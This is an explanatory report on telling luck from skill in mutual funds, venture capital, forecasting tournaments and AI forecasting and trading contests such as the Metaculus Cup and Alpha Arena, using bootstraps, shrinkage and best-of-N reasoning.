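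To look for them, Fama and French used a bootstrap, a method that creates artificial histories by drawing repeatedly from the real one. They had 3,156 funds and the 273 months from January 1984 to September 2006, and proceeded as follows:

1. Estimate each fund's alpha, and subtract it from the fund's return in every month. Each fund keeps its real volatility, its factor exposures and its occasional extreme months, but its true alpha is now exactly zero.
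2. Draw 273 months at random, with replacement, so that some months appear several times and others not at all. Use the same months for every fund and for the factors.
3. Run the regression again for every fund on these months. Some funds now show positive or negative alphas, purely because of which months came up.
4. Sort the funds by t-statistic, and record the value at each percentile.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 10,000 simulated histories, and compare their percentiles with those of the real funds.

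The bootstrap uses the funds' own returns to estimate how results vary by luck, whereas the hurdle in the deflated Sharpe ratio assumes a bell curve. This matters because Kosowski and colleagues found that the alphas of about half of all funds do not follow a bell curve. Sorting by t-statistic instead of alpha keeps the top ranks from filling with funds that have short records or take large risks, whose alphas are the noisiest.

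The table shows the three-factor results. Net returns are what investors receive, and gross returns add back the expenses that funds charge.

| Percentile of funds | Average t-statistic when every alpha is zero | Real funds, net | Real funds, gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −2.50 | −3.87 | −3.07 |
| 10th | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
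| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

For net returns, an alpha of zero means a manager has just enough skill to cover costs. The real funds did worse than simulated funds with zero true alpha at almost every percentile. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample, and their managers probably had excellent reputations. But in about 92% of the simulated histories, the fund at that rank had a higher t-statistic. Fama and French conclude that most of these successful funds had negative true alphas that were masked by good luck.

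Only the top 3% of funds did about as well as luck would produce if all managers could cover their costs. Fama and French think this group mixes some managers who more than cover their costs with worse managers who were extremely lucky. Nobody can tell from their records which are which. The group as a whole had an estimated true alpha of about zero, which an investor could also get from a cheap index fund that copies the market.

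Gross returns show more evidence of both good and bad managers, because the best real funds did better than the best simulated ones and the worst did worse. To estimate how much skill varies, Fama and French gave the simulated funds true alphas drawn from a bell curve, and widened the curve until the simulated percentiles matched the real ones. The best match was a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, with a plausible range from 0.75% to 1.75%. On that estimate, about one fund in six has a true gross alpha above 1.25% a year, and about one in 40 has one above 2.5%.

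With a skill spread of 1.25% and a standard error of 3.4%, the multiplier in the shrinkage formula is about 0.12. A fund with an estimated gross alpha of 10% a year then has an expected true alpha of about 1.2%, roughly what the average fund charges in expenses. The best guess is that its investors will about break even against the benchmark.

### Why two bootstraps disagreed

Kosowski and colleagues, in a study published in 2006, had used a similar bootstrap and reached a more favorable conclusion. Among 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002, luck alone should have produced nine with a net alpha above 10% a year, but 29 funds exceeded that level. The researchers inferred that a sizable minority of managers pick stocks well enough to more than cover their costs. They estimated that about half of the funds with an alpha above 7% had skilled managers and the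 other half were lucky.

The studies differ in how they simulate luck. Kosowski and colleagues drew months separately for each fund in their main tests. But funds often own the same stocks, so their luck is correlated. If each fund draws its own months, good and bad luck largely cancel across the group, and the percentiles hardly change from one simulated history to the next. If all the funds share the same months, the percentiles vary much more, because many funds are sometimes lucky together. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods and also found that separate draws make the range of luck look narrow, so a real result can fall outside that range even if the managers have no skill.

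Kosowski and colleagues also required 60 months of returns, which leaves out funds that failed early, and their data began nine years earlier. Fama and French changed these features one after another. Using net returns and four factors, the table gives the share of simulated histories in which the fund at the 95th percentile did worse than the real fund at that percentile. A share near 100% is evidence that some managers more than cover their costs.

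| Method and data | Simulated histories that the real funds beat |
|---|---|
| Separate draws, 60-month rule, 1975–2002 | more than 99% |
| Shared draws, 60-month rule, 1975–2002 | 82% |
| Shared draws, Fama and French's rules for including funds, 1975–2002 | 68% |
| Shared draws, Fama and French's rules, 1984–2006 | 24% |

The last step makes the largest difference. Managers may have had more skill in the 1970s and early 1980s, or the older data may overstate their performance. Kosowski and colleagues had already found that good managers became rarer after 1990.

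Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on simulated data where they knew which funds had skill. When no fund had any, the method of Kosowski and colleagues, set to a 5% error rate, falsely detected skill in 8.5% to 23% of cases, depending on the percentile examined. The method of Fama and French often missed real skill. Harvey and Liu gave one fund in 20 a true alpha equal to three-quarters of its residual volatility (4.5% a year for the fund in the earlier example). At a 10% error rate, the test detected the presence of skilled funds in at most 15% of cases. These figures come from simulations of 186 funds over five years, a much smaller sample than Fama and French had.

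The fault arises from funds with short histories. A fund that existed for 23 of the 273 months may appear in a simulated history for only 11 months. A t-statistic from 11 months is much more likely to be huge by chance than one from 23, so the simulated winners look too good and the real ones look ordinary by comparison. Simulated histories can also include too many months for a fund, but this does not offset the error, because extra months thin the tails of the distribution only slightly, while missing months fatten them a lot. Fama and French had noticed both problems but expected them to cancel out. Harvey and Liu recommend keeping the shared draws but using only funds with longer records, or discarding implausible t-statistics from the simulations. With either repair, the evidence for skill lies between the two original conclusions.

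### What share of the winners were lucky?

An investor choosing funds needs to know which managers are skilled, not just whether any are. *Robust Mutual Fund Selection with False Discovery Rate Control* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 100 funds, ten of which have skilled managers. A test with a 5% error rate will pass four or five of the other 90 by luck. If all ten skilled managers also pass, nearly a third of the funds that pass will be there by luck. This share is called the false discovery rate.

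The example optimistically assumes that the test finds every skilled manager. With a true alpha of 2%, a residual volatility of 6% and ten years of data, a one-sided test finds only about 28% of them. The list of winners would then contain about three skilled managers and four or five lucky ones.

Nobody knows in advance how many funds have zero alpha, but the p-values contain a clue. When a fund's true alpha is zero, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Funds with large alphas of either sign mostly have p-values near 0. The upper half of the range therefore contains almost only zero-alpha funds, and about half of them. Lan and Du (2014), in *A Factor-Adjusted Multiple Testing Procedure with Application to Mutual Fund Selection*, write the estimate as

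share with zero alpha = (number of p-values above λ) / (N × (1 − λ))

where N is the number of funds and λ is a cut-off such as 0.5. If 380 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.5, the estimated share is 380/500, or 76%. Suppose that 25 of the 1,000 have significantly positive alphas in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 760 zero-alpha funds should supply 2.5% of their number, or 19, by luck. About six of the 25 winners are then skilled, and the false discovery rate among them is 76%.

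Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, applied this reasoning to 2,076 US stock funds from 1975 to 2006. They estimated that 75.4% of the funds had a true alpha of zero after costs, 24.0% had a negative alpha and only 0.6% had a positive one. The share with positive alphas was substantial before 1996 but had almost vanished by 2006. A manager whose fund has zero alpha after costs still has some ability, since their stock picks earn enough to cover the fund's expenses and trading costs.

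This seems to contradict Fama and French, who thought that most funds had negative true alphas after costs. But a fund with a true alpha of −1% and a standard error of 3.4% has an expected t-statistic of only −0.3, so its p-value could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, and the method counts it as a zero-alpha fund. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) found in simulations that the method put 65% of funds with true alphas of 2% or −2% a year into the zero group. The 75.4% estimate is therefore probably too high, and the method misses both skilled and unskilled funds.

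In a 2022 reply, the inventors of the method accepted that the bias exists but argued that its size depends on the assumptions in the simulations and the length of the data. When they extended the sample to 2018, the chance of misclassifying a fund with an alpha of 2%, which most investors would consider large, fell to 32%. The two sides largely agree that the bias arises because fund returns contain little signal and a lot of noise.

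The formula is also reliable only if the funds' luck is weakly correlated, which fails when many funds share an exposure that the regression leaves out, such as a bet on one industry. Lan and Du estimate these hidden factors from the residuals and remove them before testing. Extreme months can also distort ordinary regression estimates, so Zhao, Sun and Feng (2026) give them less weight in *Optimal Radial Weighting for Robust Mutual Fund Selection*. In their simulations with fat-tailed returns, this method detected a larger share of the skilled funds than older methods did.

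### Skill in dollars

All these tests measure skill as a percentage return, which Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen argue is the wrong unit. They start from a model that Berk published with Richard Green in 2004. In that model, a manager has a fixed ability to find underpriced stocks, but the more money the fund holds, the more its own trades move prices against it. Investors add money to funds with good returns until alpha after costs falls to zero. In equilibrium, a brilliant manager and an adequate one both deliver an alpha of zero, but the brilliant one runs a much larger fund.

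In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015), Berk and van Binsbergen measure skill by multiplying a fund's gross alpha by its assets. A manager who earns a gross alpha of 5% on $100 million adds $5 million a year, while one who earns 1% on $10 billion adds $100 million. They found that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and that differences between managers persisted for as long as ten years. If they are right, percentage alphas miss much of the skill that exists, because investors' money has already competed away the excess returns.

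Fama and French accept that the theory is attractive but say their results contradict most of its predictions. The model implies that funds should earn zero alpha after costs, but they found that funds as a group earn negative alpha. They also point out that the model's investors have a positive total alpha before costs, which is impossible for active investors as a whole because each one's gain is another's loss. Their evidence on size is mixed. The best large funds had lower t-statistics than the best small ones, as they should if size hurts returns. But the worst large funds were at least as bad as the worst small ones, although under the model investors should have withdrawn their money from them.

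Regression to the mean predicts that a star fund will become ordinary if its early record was lucky. The Berk and Green model predicts the same if the manager was skilled but attracted too much money. The later returns alone can't distinguish the two explanations, so one also has to know how the fund's size changed.

### Venture capitalists against random draws

Venture capitalists invest in young companies, most of which return little while a few return a great deal. In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) compared these investors' portfolios with a no-skill baseline, the spread of results that random choices would have produced in the same environment. Using public records of 26,522 start-ups and 8,249 investors, they scored each investment by dividing the amount the company raised in its next funding round by the amount it raised in the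 current one. An investment scored zero if no new round followed within three years. Each investor's result was the average score across their portfolio.

For the baseline, the researchers replaced every deal in a portfolio with a random deal from the same year, industry group and region, and repeated this 1,000 times, so an investor who specialised in software during a software boom gets no credit for the boom. The real portfolios closely resembled the random ones. Average multiples of 5 or more were no more common among the real portfolios, and the share of portfolios in which every company scored zero was only about two percentage points lower.

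Knicker and colleagues also compared each investor with the result that luck would produce at the same rank. The top investor is compared with the expected best of all the random portfolios, the 50th with the expected 50th best, and so on. Even the highest-ranked investors did not exceed the baseline for their rank, and most of them fell somewhat short of it. The same kind of test on 2,810 stock analysts shuffled forecast errors among those who covered the same company. The most accurate analysts were no more accurate than the luckiest would be after shuffling.

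These findings don't show that venture capitalists lack skill. The random portfolios consisted of deals that other venture capitalists had chosen, so the test measures whether some investors choose better than their peers and can't detect any skill that they all share. The amount a company raises is also a crude measure of an investor's returns. A profitable company that needs no more money scores zero, the same as a bankrupt one, and a large stake counts no more than a small one. Knicker and colleagues warn against using the result to judge individual managers, and cite earlier studies that found persistent performance in venture capital. But the result means that an investor's place at the top of the ranking is weak evidence of skill, since random choices would have put somebody equally high.

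### Many agents, long records and the failures left in

Methods that compare a whole group's results with what luck would produce need a large group. If the standard deviation of true alphas were 1.75% a year instead of 1.25%, the standard deviation of estimated monthly alphas would be 0.316% instead of 0.299%, because luck accounts for most of the spread either way. Fama and French could distinguish these two cases because they had 3,156 funds. If luck is independent across funds, researchers can estimate the spread from a sample of that size to within about 0.004 percentage points. With six agents, they could estimate it only to within about 0.09 percentage points, which is several times the difference between the two cases.

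Researchers can use the results of a large group of managers to estimate how much skill varies, but they need a long record for each manager to identify who is skilled. The 36-year figure in the earlier example holds only if the manager's skill and style stay the same throughout.

The data must also include the funds that did badly. Fama and French had returns going back to 1962 but concentrated on those from 1984 onward, because in the earlier years about 15% of funds reported their returns only once a year. These funds earned on average 5.29 percentage points a year less than the ones that reported monthly. A study of monthly returns has to leave them out, which raises the average return by 0.65 points a year, half the standard deviation of skill that Fama and French were trying to measure.

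## Can a more extreme success be weaker evidence of skill?

The shrinkage formula always gives a higher estimate of skill for a higher result because it assumes that luck varies equally for all agents. If some agents take much more risk than others, the very best results come mostly from them. When these risk-takers are also less skilled, expected skill rises with the result up to a point and then falls.

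### Careful and reckless agents

Suppose nine in ten agents are careful, and their results follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The rest are reckless, and their results follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. An agent's skill is its mean result, so the expected skill of an agent of unknown type equals the probability that it is careful.

A careful agent can easily reach a result of 2. Multiplying each group's share by its density at 2 gives 0.9 × 0.242 = 0.218 for careful agents and 0.1 × 0.106 = 0.011 for reckless ones, so the probability that the agent is reckless is about 5%. A result of 5 is four standard deviations above the careful mean but fewer than two above the reckless mean. The products are 0.00012 and 0.0033, so the probability that the agent is reckless rises to about 96%.

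| Result | Probability that the agent is reckless | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 0 | 6% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 58% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.04 |

Expected skill peaks at a result just above 1. An observer choosing an agent for the next run should prefer one that scored −2 to one that scored 5, since there is a fair chance that the −2 came from a careful agent with bad luck.

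For a result x, the odds that the agent is reckless are

odds of reckless = (1/27) × exp((x − 1)²/2 − x²/18)

The first term in the exponent comes from the careful group and grows nine times as fast as the second, so a result that is extreme enough is always more likely to have come from the reckless group. With two groups like these and bell-shaped luck, expected skill falls among the highest results whenever the group with the wider spread has the lower mean. If the reckless agents had the higher mean, an extreme success would be good evidence of skill. If both groups had the same spread, expected skill would rise with every increase in the result.

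A higher result can indicate lower skill even when risk-takers are no less skilled on average. Suppose skill has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among both careful and reckless agents, but luck has a standard deviation of 1 for the careful and 3 for the reckless. Shrinkage then multiplies a careful agent's result by 0.5 and a reckless agent's by only 0.1. With the same mix of nine careful agents to one reckless agent, expected skill rises to about 1.25 at a result of 3.3, then falls to about 0.63 near 6 because the result is now more likely to have come from a reckless agent. Beyond that, expected skill rises again, but slowly.

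In this version, the fall in estimated skill disappears once the observer knows which type the agent is, because within each type a higher result always implies more skill. Evidence about risk, such as the size of an agent's bets or the swings in its balance during a run, can therefore improve the estimate more than a more precise measurement of the final result.

### Luck that feeds on itself

Agents can also differ in how strongly early luck carries over into later results. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu modelled this in 2012. In a simple version of the idea, each game has 50 rounds, and the agent's skill is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. In nine games out of ten, the rounds are independent, and the agent succeeds in each with a probability equal to its skill. In the remaining games, each round after the first has a 90% chance of repeating the previous outcome and a 10% chance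 of being a fresh attempt, in which success again depends on skill.

An agent with 32 successes out of 50 has a 98% probability of being the more skilled type, but an agent with 50 out of 50 has only an 81% probability. If rounds are independent, even the better agent would produce a perfect record only about once in 120 billion games, so a perfect record almost certainly comes from a game in which outcomes repeat. In those games, the better agent has a perfect record 8% of the time and the weaker agent 2% of the time.

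*A normative theory of luck* (2023) compares Denrell and Liu's model with two earlier ones by the organisation theorist James March. In March's models, expected merit probably levels off beyond a certain degree of success, either because competition has left only highly skilled agents or because winning takes excessive risk. In Denrell and Liu's model, the most successful agents can be less able than those just below them. This can happen without competition, provided that success makes further success more likely. People do not seem to allow for this. In Denrell and Liu's experiment on whom people choose to imitate, participants tended to favour the top performers, although the model implies that these are not the most skilled.

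Fat-tailed luck can make a more extreme success weaker evidence of skill even when every agent takes the same risk. Suppose that half of all agents have a skill of 1 and half a skill of 0, and that each result is the sum of skill and luck, where luck follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. An agent with a result of 2.3 has a 76% probability of being skilled. The probability falls to 60% at a result of 10 and to 51% at 100, close to the initial 50%. Either kind of agent would need extreme luck to reach 100, and one point of skill barely changes the probability of doing so. If luck instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the odds that an agent with a result of 10 was skilled would be more than 13,000 to 1.

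Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show in *When More Selection is Worse* that the average skill of agents who survive successive rounds of selection may rise at first and later decline, even if skill is unrelated to risk-taking. In their model, this happens when luck persists from one period to the next and has a long-tailed distribution. Only agents with extreme results survive many rounds, and extreme results are then only weak evidence of skill.

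### Forecasters who called the extreme event

An economist who predicts a crash that nobody else expected can become famous for it. Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that such a success may indicate poor judgment. The reason, according to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. Denrell and Fang derived their result from a model of forecasting and compared it with two laboratory experiments and the records of professional forecasters.

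For example, let inflation deviate from its usual level by an amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each forecaster sees a signal equal to the true deviation plus noise, which also has a standard deviation of 1. By the same shrinkage rule as before, the most accurate forecast is half the signal, and its average squared error is 0.5. A forecaster who overreacts and reports the whole signal has an average squared error of 1.

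Suppose the true deviation is 3, a rare event. The overreacting forecaster comes within 0.5 of it 38% of the time, and the sensible one 2.3% of the time. If the two kinds are equally common, a forecaster who comes that close has a 94% chance of being an overreactor.

The field data came from *The Wall Street Journal*'s half-yearly survey, in which about 50 economists forecast output, unemployment, inflation and similar figures. According to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), Denrell and Fang used the surveys from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst with the highest number and proportion of correct extreme predictions had by far the worst overall record. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts”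 Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, adds that the most accurate forecasters were those whose predictions stayed closest to the conventional view. Forecasters whose contrarian predictions came true once or twice gained a reputation as sages, although most of their predictions were wrong.

These data cover three years without an American recession, so an economist who was good at predicting recessions had no chance to show it. The theory also doesn't imply that every correct extreme call is a bad sign. If some forecasters in the example had much better information, with noise of only 0.3, and weighted it properly, they would come within 0.5 of the extreme event 82% of the time and would beat the overreactors both on that event and on average.

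Counting false alarms can distinguish well-informed forecasters from overreactors. A deviation of 2.5 or more occurs in 0.6% of periods, but the overreactor predicts such a deviation in 3.9% of periods, so at least five out of six of these predictions are wrong. The well-informed forecaster predicts one in only 0.5% of periods. Anyone who grades forecasters only when disaster struck will miss the false alarms and give the best marks to people who always predict disaster.

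The reasoning behind a forecast is also evidence of skill. In a 2006 speech, the economist Nouriel Roubini warned that a housing collapse would spread through the financial system. FT Alphaville defends him on the grounds that the speech's arguments were strong and would have been useful even if he had been wrong about how bad the recession would be.

### What a prize for first place rewards

A contest that rewards only the winner gives agents a reason to consider their rivals when choosing risks, which the agents in these examples do not do. Finishing second is no better than finishing last. Suppose 100 of the careful agents from the first example compete, each with a 1% chance of winning. If one turns reckless, its average result falls from 1 to 0, but its chance of winning rises to about 12%. Traders can make the same switch by borrowing to take larger positions.

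The winner of such a contest is also more likely to be reckless in a larger field, even when the share of reckless agents is the same. With nine careful agents and one reckless one, the reckless agent wins about 21% of the time. With 90 careful agents and ten reckless ones, a reckless agent wins about 73% of the time.

Forecasting contests that reward only first place have the same weakness, even with a scoring rule that normally rewards honesty. Under the squared-error rule, a forecaster who gives an event a probability q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is lowest when q is the probability the forecaster believes. Suppose ten forecasters all think an event has a 60% chance. If they all say so, they tie, and each has one chance in ten of the prize. If one of them announces 100% instead, that forecaster wins alone whenever the event happens,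 which is 60% of the time, even though their expected penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.40.

Lichtendahl and Winkler found in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that forecasters who care about beating their rivals should usually report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Jens Witkowski and colleagues note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that such misreporting also happens in real competitions. One remedy they propose is to draw the winner by lottery, giving each forecaster a chance that rises in proportion to how much they outscored the others. A forecaster who wants to win then does best by reporting what they believe. But the lottery makes a single victory even weaker evidence of skill, because it adds luck to the result.

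### Why the best forecasters seldom win

Even if everybody reports honestly, the most accurate forecaster may have little chance of winning. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 entrants and 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each entrant had a fixed error size, spread evenly across entrants from 0 to 30 percentage points, and each forecast was randomly too high or too low by that amount.

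When only two entrants competed, the better forecaster usually won. A forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 points 78% of the time, and beat one with a typical error of 20 points 92% of the time. But in the full tournament of 300 entrants, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate entrants never won.

Aldous explains this with a simpler case, in which every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and gets a penalty of exactly 25 over 100 questions. A rival who randomly says 40% or 60% has an expected penalty of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the rival beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. Against 20 such rivals, the perfect forecaster would lose to at least one about 95% of the time. The most accurate entrants all give nearly the same answers, so together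 they have little more chance of winning than one of them would alone. The less accurate entrants' answers spread out around the true probabilities, and a few entrants happen to err toward the actual outcomes.

The paradox depends on some forecasters being almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 5 to 15 points, better forecasters soon became more likely to win than worse ones, though the top few still won less often than intuition suggests. Aldous considers it a serious simplification to treat the errors as independent, because people who study the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction.

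The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, called its top 2% superforecasters, and they remained highly accurate over the next two years and hundreds of questions. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back toward the average. But the organisers also put them into elite teams, which may have improved their forecasts, so the later results do not measure individual skill alone.

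### AI systems in the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, open to both people and bots (AI systems that forecast automatically). AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Cup, whose result came out in September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that this was the first time an AI had won.

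The order near the top was still changing late in the season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the leaderboard on 20 August, when a bot named laertes led with 661 points. Two people followed with 621 and 588, and two more bots with 557 and 533. AI systems finished in the top two places, so at least one bot must have overtaken both people in the remaining questions.

First place in a large open contest is weak evidence that the winning bot is the best forecaster, for the reasons Aldous gives. Bots taking the top two places is better evidence about AI systems as a group. If ten of 50 serious entrants were bots and all 50 were equally good, bots would take both places only about 4% of the time. The real probability depends on how many bots took part, and it would be higher if the bots used similar language models and so tended to do well or badly together. Bots that were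 no better than people on average but took bolder positions would also appear more often at both the top and the bottom.

Results from other seasons help to rule out a single lucky summer. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that its system came third in the spring 2026 Cup. Metaculus's own bots have done less well. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of them ranked 33rd of 1,130 entrants in spring, but most of those entrants answered few questions. The bot also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

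Metaculus also makes a comparison that does not depend on who happens to come first, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. These figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so the result shows that the teams were close but not that they were equal, and the data are compatible with a true lead of about 6 points for either team.

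This design has several advantages over the Cup for comparing AI with people. Both teams answer identical questions, the result is an average over ten forecasters on each side, and the professionals were chosen for their earlier records. Selection may still inflate the bots' score. If the leaderboard used to pick the ten best of many bots includes the comparison questions, part of their score is luck on those questions. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, but that team included many weak systems, so the gap is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

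In the individual rankings from the same comparison, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, whereas AI systems took the top two places in the Cup. The contests had different questions and different entrants, and few of the people in an open contest are professionals. Cup entrants can also revise their forecasts while a question remains open, and software can do this for every question every day, so the Cup may partly reward diligence.

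A third design covers more AI systems but compares them with people less directly. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from ForecastBench in July 2026 that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.8 for the best specialised AI forecasters and 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, on a scale where constant answers of 50% score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems answered different ones later. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable as time passes.

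The evidence that bots have improved rapidly is stronger than the evidence about which side is now ahead. In Metaculus's team comparisons, the bots trailed the professionals by 17.7 points in the first quarter of 2025 and by 20.0 in the second, and both deficits were statistically significant. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The change between those two seasons is well within the noise, but the gain of nearly 20 points since the second quarter of 2025 is more than four times its standard error, if the earlier comparison was about as precise as the latest. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and a year later judged that they were close.

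## What have live trading contests shown about the skill of AI models?

A trading contest usually ends with one balance per model, whereas forecasting contests score an AI system on hundreds of separate questions. That balance can swing widely when the models trade with borrowed money. The best-known example is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, in which DeepSeek V3.1 briefly more than doubled its money. In the first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each received $10,000 of real money and traded without human help.

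### Alpha Arena's first season

The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts let a trader bet on a price rising (going long) or falling (going short), with positions much larger than the money in the account. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received the same instructions, recent prices, some technical indicators and its own account status every two or three minutes, but no news. It could reply with an order specifying the coin, direction, size, leverage (the size of the position relative to the money backing it) and exit plan. A Chinese review of the contests, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), gives the maximum leverage as 20 times.

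One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's trades shows how quickly luck could change an account's balance. On 19 October, with about $10,259 in its account, the model bought bitcoin worth about $67,000. Bitcoin rose 2.6% over the next 16 hours and the account grew by 20%, mostly because of that position. By then the model's bets on three coins added up to 7.4 times its balance, so a 5% fall in all three would have cost it about 37% of its money, unless its stop-loss orders (automatic sales at a set price) had limited the loss. The model finished the season down about 31%.

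Nof1's contest design increased the role of luck. In early tests, the models traded so often that fees consumed their small gains, so Nof1 introduced leverage and changed the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions. Qwen3 Max, the winner, made only 43 trades. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that between 25% and 30% of each model's trades made money, so Qwen's profit came from about a dozen trades.

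Published final balances differ by source. The table shows balances calculated from the profits and losses that Protos reported, alongside a list from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, that ForkLog published.

| Model | Final balance from Protos's figures | Final balance in ForkLog's list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
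| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The first column is probably the official one. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* cites the organisers as reporting a 22.3% gain for Qwen and a loss of more than 62% for GPT-5, and only the first column matches both figures. The columns show the same two profitable models but put Grok and Gemini in opposite orders.

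According to the first column, the six accounts together fell from $60,000 to about $43,200. Qwen finished 1.46 standard deviations above the average of the six. If all six results had been random draws from the same bell curve, the best would be expected to finish about 1.33 standard deviations above the average. Qwen's result was therefore about what one should expect from the luckiest of six equally good traders. This doesn't prove that the six were equally good, because differences in skill would also have increased the standard deviation.

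A 17-day contest could hardly have identified an excellent trader. Suppose a model has a true Sharpe ratio of 2 a year, which few professional investors sustain. Its expected profit over the contest is only 0.43 standard deviations above zero, because the contest lasts about a twentieth of a year. It would need about 21 contests of that length to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. Leverage doesn't help, since it leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged.

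While the season was still running, Nof1 wrote that it did not expect any model to do well and that "early successes may be the result of luck." It listed the small sample, the short period and possible bias from the prompt as flaws, and said a single run could not identify a permanent best model. It had also seen the rankings change from one test run to another.

The models' trading styles were more stable than their rankings. Across runs, Qwen consistently took the largest positions, and Claude hardly ever bet that prices would fall. Qwen also won the season, but contests for first place favour risk-takers, so there is reason to be cautious about treating its win as evidence of skill.

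The contest's results depended on the prompt as well as the model. In an early version, the price data ran from newest to oldest, and several models read it in the opposite order even though the prompt stated the order. Reversing the data fixed the error. A model that fails under one prompt may therefore do better under another, and a ranking from a single prompt applies only to the models as run with that prompt and software.

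### Would random trades have done as well?

Around 27 October, both Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, tested how surprising that was by simulating a trader who made random trades in the same coins, with similar leverage and trading frequency. The random trader did as well as the leading model in about 10% of cases.

That figure applies to a single trader chosen in advance, but people noticed the leader because it was ahead of five others. By the best-of-N formula, the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do as well is

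1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

So even if none of the models had any skill, there was nearly an even chance of seeing a leader like this one.

The choice of date also favoured the leaders. Someone who waits for an impressive balance before writing about it is in effect testing whether a trader reached that level at any point. If a balance moves like a random walk with no trend, it is about twice as likely to touch a high level during a period as to finish above it. On that assumption, about 20% of random traders would have reached the leader's level at some time by 27 October, and at least one of six would have done so about 74% of the time.

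Two models had doubled their money, which is more surprising. If six random traders each had an independent 10% chance of doubling their money, at least two would succeed about 11% of the time. But the models all traded the same six coins, whose prices tend to rise and fall together, so their results were not independent. Protos reports that the models' results peaked on 27 October and fell afterwards. This correlation makes two successes by luck more likely than 11%.

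Ross's simulation is rough, and its 10% figure depends on how closely the random trader's leverage matched the models'. If the random trader took more risk than the models, it would double its money too often, and the comparison would understate the models' skill. Ross also compared the models' final balances with the simulated ones and concluded that none of the models had done better than random trading.

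### A second contest and eleven arenas

Nof1 ran a follow-up contest from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded contracts tied to American technology stocks under four sets of rules, each starting with $10,000 per set. One set was a baseline, one imposed strict limits on losses, one showed the models their rivals' results, and one allowed maximum leverage. According to a May 2026 Bloomberg article on ThinkAdvisor, only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the accounts together lost about a third of their money.

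The first season's winners did not repeat their success in the second. Shortly after the second season closed, Aigazine, a minor news site, reported that Qwen3 Max had $5,953 and DeepSeek V3.1 had $5,940 left of their starting $10,000. GPT 5.1, whose predecessor had lost the most in the first season, was ahead of both at $8,912. Regression to the mean predicts this if the first ranking was mostly luck. But the second season also used different assets and rules, so a model suited to cryptocurrency could have fallen behind for that reason.

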